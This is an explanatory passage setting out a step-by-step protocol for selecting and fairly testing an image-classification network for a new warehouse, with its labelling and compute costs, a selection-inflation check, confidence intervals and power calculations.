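| Step | What the team does | Cost |
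|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down its selection rule and divides the new warehouse's photos at random into 400 for choosing and 600 for testing | 600 labels that it can't use for choosing |
| 2 | Scores all 20 runs on the old warehouse's 1,000 photos and removes those that clearly failed | 20,000 predictions |
| 3 | Scores the remaining runs on the 400 selection photos, chooses the configuration with the best average, and takes its best run | At most 8,000 predictions |
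| 4 | Repeats the choice on random halves of the 400 photos and scores each winner on the other half | No new predictions |
| 5 | Retrains the chosen configuration with five new seeds | 5 trainings |
| 6 | Scores the chosen run, the five new runs and the system now in use on the 600 test photos | 4,200 predictions |

The protocol takes five trainings, a quarter of the 20 the team has already run, and at most 32,200 predictions. Nested cross-validation with five outer parts would repeat all 20 trainings in each part, adding 100 more. The team can skip this because it needs to check one network and has kept a test set for it.

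Step 2 removes only failed runs because small differences at the old warehouse may not carry over to the new one. In step 3, if one run is right and the other wrong on 10% of the 400 selection photos, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.10/400), or about 1.6 percentage points. Averaging four seeds reduces the part of this noise that is specific to each run. The best run within the chosen configuration may still be mostly lucky, but using it requires no extra training.

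Step 4 gives a rough estimate of selection inflation. If the winners average 88% on the halves used to choose them and 85% on the other halves, the inflation is about three points with 200 photos and should be somewhat smaller with all 400. The team should not report the 85% as its final result, because that figure estimates how well the selection procedure performs with half as many photos and may be an average over several different winners.

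Before step 6, the team fixes every network and decision threshold. If the chosen run scores 85%, the 95% interval is about 82 to 88%. If exactly one of the chosen run and the current system is correct on 10% of photos, the paired test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 3.6 points. Detecting a one-point improvement with the same power would take about 7,800 test photos, so the team should decide in advance whether such a small gain would justify the labelling.

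The five new runs show whether the configuration works reliably. If four score near 85% and one scores 60%, anyone who retrains the network should expect occasional failures, although the chosen network is unaffected. If the chosen network scores too low to use, the team can return to the other candidates, but it will need new labels from the second warehouse to test the next choice as fairly.
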